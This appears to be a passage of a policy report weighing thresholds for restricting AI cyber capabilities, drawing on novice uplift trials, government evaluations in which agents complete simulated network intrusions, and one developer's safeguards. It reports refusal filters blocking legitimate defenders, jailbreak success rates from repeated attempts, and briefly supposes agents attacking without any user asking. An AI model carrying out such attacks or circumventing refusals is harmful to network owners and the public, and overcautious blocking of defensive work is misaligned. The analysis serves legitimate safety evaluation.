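| 25 June 2026 | RAND publishes its retest with agents | |
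| 7 August 2026 | | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| 1 September 2026 | | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| November 2026 | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical |

The newest models in the trial dated from August 2025. Between the start of the trial and publication, OpenAI released at least four newer models and Anthropic at least three. During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. After testing ended, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

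AISI's estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months is a better measure of progress than version numbers. Nearly ten months passed between GPT-5's release and the trial's publication, so at that rate the best models should have been able to complete tasks about four times as long by the end of that period. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend.

A developer running its own trial could act on the results without waiting four months for publication. Each of RAND's participants worked for only eight hours, so a developer with volunteers on standby could probably finish within weeks. That would still be slower than testing the model without human participants. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached its August conclusion after a few days of evaluations and took another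 25 days to confirm it.

OpenAI also prepared for High before any model had reached it, and tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out Critical. A developer could treat expert-equivalence the same way, by applying safeguards when quick tests of an agent make equivalence plausible and then using a trial to decide whether to relax them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe that human uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about deployment and safety. If safeguards were already in place, a slow study would delay the developer's product without leaving the public exposed.

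The High designation came about seven months before the Critical one, which was useful warning, but a developer still has to use that time to build the safeguards. OpenAI had to pause internal work on Astra in August because some of it did not meet the stronger security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused.

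O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers were using agent software designed for penetration testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They could work faster and more persistently at low cost, though the flaws they exploited were not new.

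OpenAI designated its first Critical model in the month this rise began, so a developer that waited for Critical would have had no warning. The High designation came about seven months earlier. It is harder to say whether an expert-equivalence threshold would have triggered in time, because the NCSC's account doesn't establish whether the attackers were novices. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects the main change to be in scale. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he attributes the coming rise in incidents to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit in far greater numbers. His explanation fits a threshold based on the volume of attacks better than one based on who is attacking.

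### When an agent does the whole attack

Automation is a stronger objection to the expert-equivalence threshold than slow trials. If a model can complete an attack chain alone, a novice and a professional using it get the same result. Comparing their skill would then be pointless, and a developer would learn more from testing the model on its own.

AISI's simulated networks provide the best evidence on how close models are to the threshold. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines in four sections. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses AISI's data, describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI later added "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site, and "Zero Energy", a hardened network.

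| Network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None of 10, averaging 16 steps |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10, averaging 22 steps |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
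| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small differences in the table mean little. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier result of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5, and even the difference between 3 and 6 in 10 could easily be chance. But the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, which the first version had not. AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new release. A developer that ran only one novice trial per named model could therefore miss an important improvement.

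The Zero Energy results are much clearer. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the network in 5 hours and 18 minutes on its fastest run, which cost about $50.

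Nobody had to guide the models through these attacks, so a novice could have started them as easily as an expert. But a real attacker has more to do. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's warning that an attacker would still have to gain initial access and "avoid or outpace" a security team. The attacker also has to choose a victim and turn the break-in into money.

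Skill could therefore still matter a great deal in the parts of an attack that the agent doesn't handle. Suppose the agent, once inside, gains control of 90% of networks, whoever runs it. A professional gets initial access to half of her targets and evades the security team 60% of the time, while a novice manages each only 20% of the time. The professional's attacks succeed 27% of the time and the novice's 3.6%. A test that started inside the network with no defenders would show no difference between them.

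This answers the objection for now, but agents could take over those tasks too. Novices can also buy access, and choosing a victim or collecting a ransom takes little hacking skill. Professional skill therefore still matters for only some of the remaining tasks.

Evading defenders is probably the most important part. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios in December 2025 that a defended network would catch long-running brute-force attacks "pretty easily". According to Diario TI, the NCSC's Peter Haigh also thinks the newest models' attacks would be detectable, but he adds that this helps only if defenders react in time. If a company's security team were away from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., an agent would have 15 hours, almost exactly as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. AISI's next version of Zero Energy will test starting positions outside and inside the network, so it should show more about access.

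### Which would come first

An AI agent that performs as well as a professional without human help should also lift a novice to professional level. If the agent and unassisted professionals each break into 60% of a set of networks, a novice who starts the agent and leaves it alone will break into 60% too. So expert-equivalence should arrive no later than this level of autonomy, provided novices can set up and operate the agent.

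The threshold could trigger before models can attack autonomously if novices supply something the model lacks. For example, a model might write excellent exploits but be unable to use a graphical interface, which an office worker could operate for it. The threshold would then give early warning of autonomous attacks, and that warning would last until the model could use the interface itself.

On RAND's challenges, the period in which novices using AI could match professionals but AI agents still needed the novices lasted six months at most. The newest chatbots in the trial dated from August 2025, and Opus 4.6, one of the models that later solved the challenges as an agent, came out in February 2026. There may have been no such period, because the 2025 models might have done better as agents than as chatbots. A trial that took five months, as RAND's did, would have used up most or all of the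 warning time.

If both conditions are met at the same time, a test of novices would provide the same information as a test of the agent but cost more. It could still be worth running occasionally, to check that novices can get the agent's full performance.

A model can also reach a lower level of autonomy before it reaches expert-equivalence, which is the worst order for an early warning. Suppose professionals would complete The Last Ones eight times in ten, compared with three in ten for the first version of Mythos Preview. The model would be well below expert-equivalence, but a criminal who ran it against 1,000 similar networks would still break into about 300. A developer that waited for expert-equivalence would apply its safeguards only after large-scale attacks had become possible.

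The order may also depend on the target. By April 2026, agents were completing some attacks alone on small networks with no active defenders. Novices and agents may both still be well short of a professional against a company with an alert security team. A single threshold for every kind of target could therefore trigger too late for small firms and too early for banks.

### Matching the safeguard to the attacker

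The safeguards a developer needs depend on the attacker. For the general public, the developer can train the model to refuse, filter its output and check users' identities. For professionals, it can offer fuller access after checking who they are and which systems they may attack. Against states, it also has to protect the model's weights, because a state that steals them can run the model without the developer's filters and can often train it to stop refusing.

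OpenAI's safeguards for Astra include all of these. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. It had already strengthened protection of the weights in August.

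Refusals that work 91.5% of the time deter a casual user more than a persistent one. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten different tricks would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI monitors accounts and can act against someone who keeps trying, so the real chance should be lower. Monitoring helps less when attackers use resold access, as the NCSC says some now do, because the account may belong to somebody else.

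A developer that uses the wrong trigger can end up protecting against the wrong attackers. Suppose a model helps state hackers find zero-days but is too difficult for novices to use. A developer that relied on expert-equivalence would see no reason to improve its security, and a state could steal the weights. Suppose another model lets novices break into badly protected firms but adds nothing to what states can do. A developer that tested only whether the model helps elite attackers would leave the public product unrestricted. If that developer then spent months securing the weights, novices could keep using the product in the meantime.

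These safeguards also take different amounts of time to put in place. A company can tighten a filter within days, but moving its research to more secure systems can take weeks or months, as OpenAI found in August. A company also has to protect a model's weights before they are stolen, because it can't recall a stolen copy. The threshold for protecting weights should therefore trigger earlier than the one for tightening refusals, even if the first people to misuse the model would be novices.

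Attacks that an AI agent carries out without any user asking for them require isolation and monitoring, because identity checks on customers would not prevent them. The evidence that triggers these safeguards has to come from how the agent behaves and what it can do on its own.

Restrictions on attackers also affect defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, even some that seemed unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its limits to prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. They could lose the kind of help AISI got in a short exercise, when it used frontier models to find configuration mistakes in its cloud systems and then made those systems more secure.

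Even an accurate filter can affect many defenders. Suppose a company receives a million cybersecurity requests and one in 1,000 is malicious. A filter that stops 90% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones would block 900 malicious requests and almost 20,000 legitimate ones, about 22 times as many. Vetted access can reduce this burden, but a small hospital with one IT worker may find it harder to get approval than a large security company.

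### How much time the safeguards buy

A company's safeguards on its own model work only until attackers can get a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's tests of models from earlier in 2025.

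GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. Sperisen and colleagues published their retest with Opus 4.6 and a sister model that same month, so by then attackers may have been able to get similar help from a model whose safeguards anyone could remove. On The Last Ones, however, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5.

If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, open models would match it between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps, but Haigh also expects open models to reach the level of the Zero Energy results during 2027. A developer that spent five months on a trial before restricting its model could miss the entire period when the restriction would have been most useful.

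### Comparing the four thresholds

The table compares the thresholds, assuming the developer tests for each one before release. The entries are judgements, since no developer has published a comparison of all four.

| Threshold | Likely lead time | Cost of testing | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-equivalence | Short if agents soon need no help; none for attacks by skilled people | High: up to hundreds of professionals, and weeks or months | Refusals and identity checks for ordinary users and small defenders | Novices keep using a dangerous product |
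| Attack volume | Long if agents can attack many weak targets before they match professionals | Moderate to high: skilled operators and many different networks | Limits on running many agents, including for large defensive scans | Many ordinary break-ins at once |
| Cost per attack | Long if costs fall gradually; short after a sudden jump | Low to moderate once the tasks and wages are fixed | Restrictions on a model that makes attacks cheaper but no more common | More small organisations become worth attacking |
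| Help to skilled attackers | Long if experts benefit before they package tools for others | Moderate: fewer experts, but scarce ones | Delays for vetted defenders and costly protection of the weights | Serious attacks that may stay secret |

At the median price, 12 agent runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000, while a large human trial with a 20-hour attack would cost $451,000 in professionals' wages. An agent test also requires building a network, which took AISI five months, but the developer can reuse it until models complete it too easily. However, a low agent score could understate the risk if a person could easily help the model past the point where it got stuck.

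An agent test could inform any of the four thresholds by showing how many attacks one operator can run, what each attack costs, or how little skill the operator needs. It is most directly useful for the volume and cost thresholds, because neither requires the agent to perform as well as a professional.

False alarms can be expensive too. OpenAI says that securing its research environments led to great costs and delays. These followed both the Hugging Face incident and the possible Critical finding, so the threshold can't account for all of them. Still, they show that a threshold that leads a company to pause development needs better evidence than one that leads it to add a filter.

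How sure a developer should be before adding safeguards depends on what they cost and how much harm they would prevent. If safeguards would cost society $40 million a year and prevent $400 million of harm a year once the model has reached the threshold, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that it has done so is above 10%. If they cost $200 million, the chance would have to be above 50%. A developer that considers only its own losses will require too high a probability, because most of the harm falls on other people.

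If a developer underestimates how much its model helps novices, a wave of clumsy attacks may soon reveal the mistake, and the developer can restrict the model if it hosts it. But a spy agency that uses a model to find a new way into government networks will try to keep it secret for years, so the developer may never learn that it underestimated the model's help to elite attackers. Developers therefore have more reason to act on weak evidence of help to elite attackers than on equally weak evidence of help to novices.
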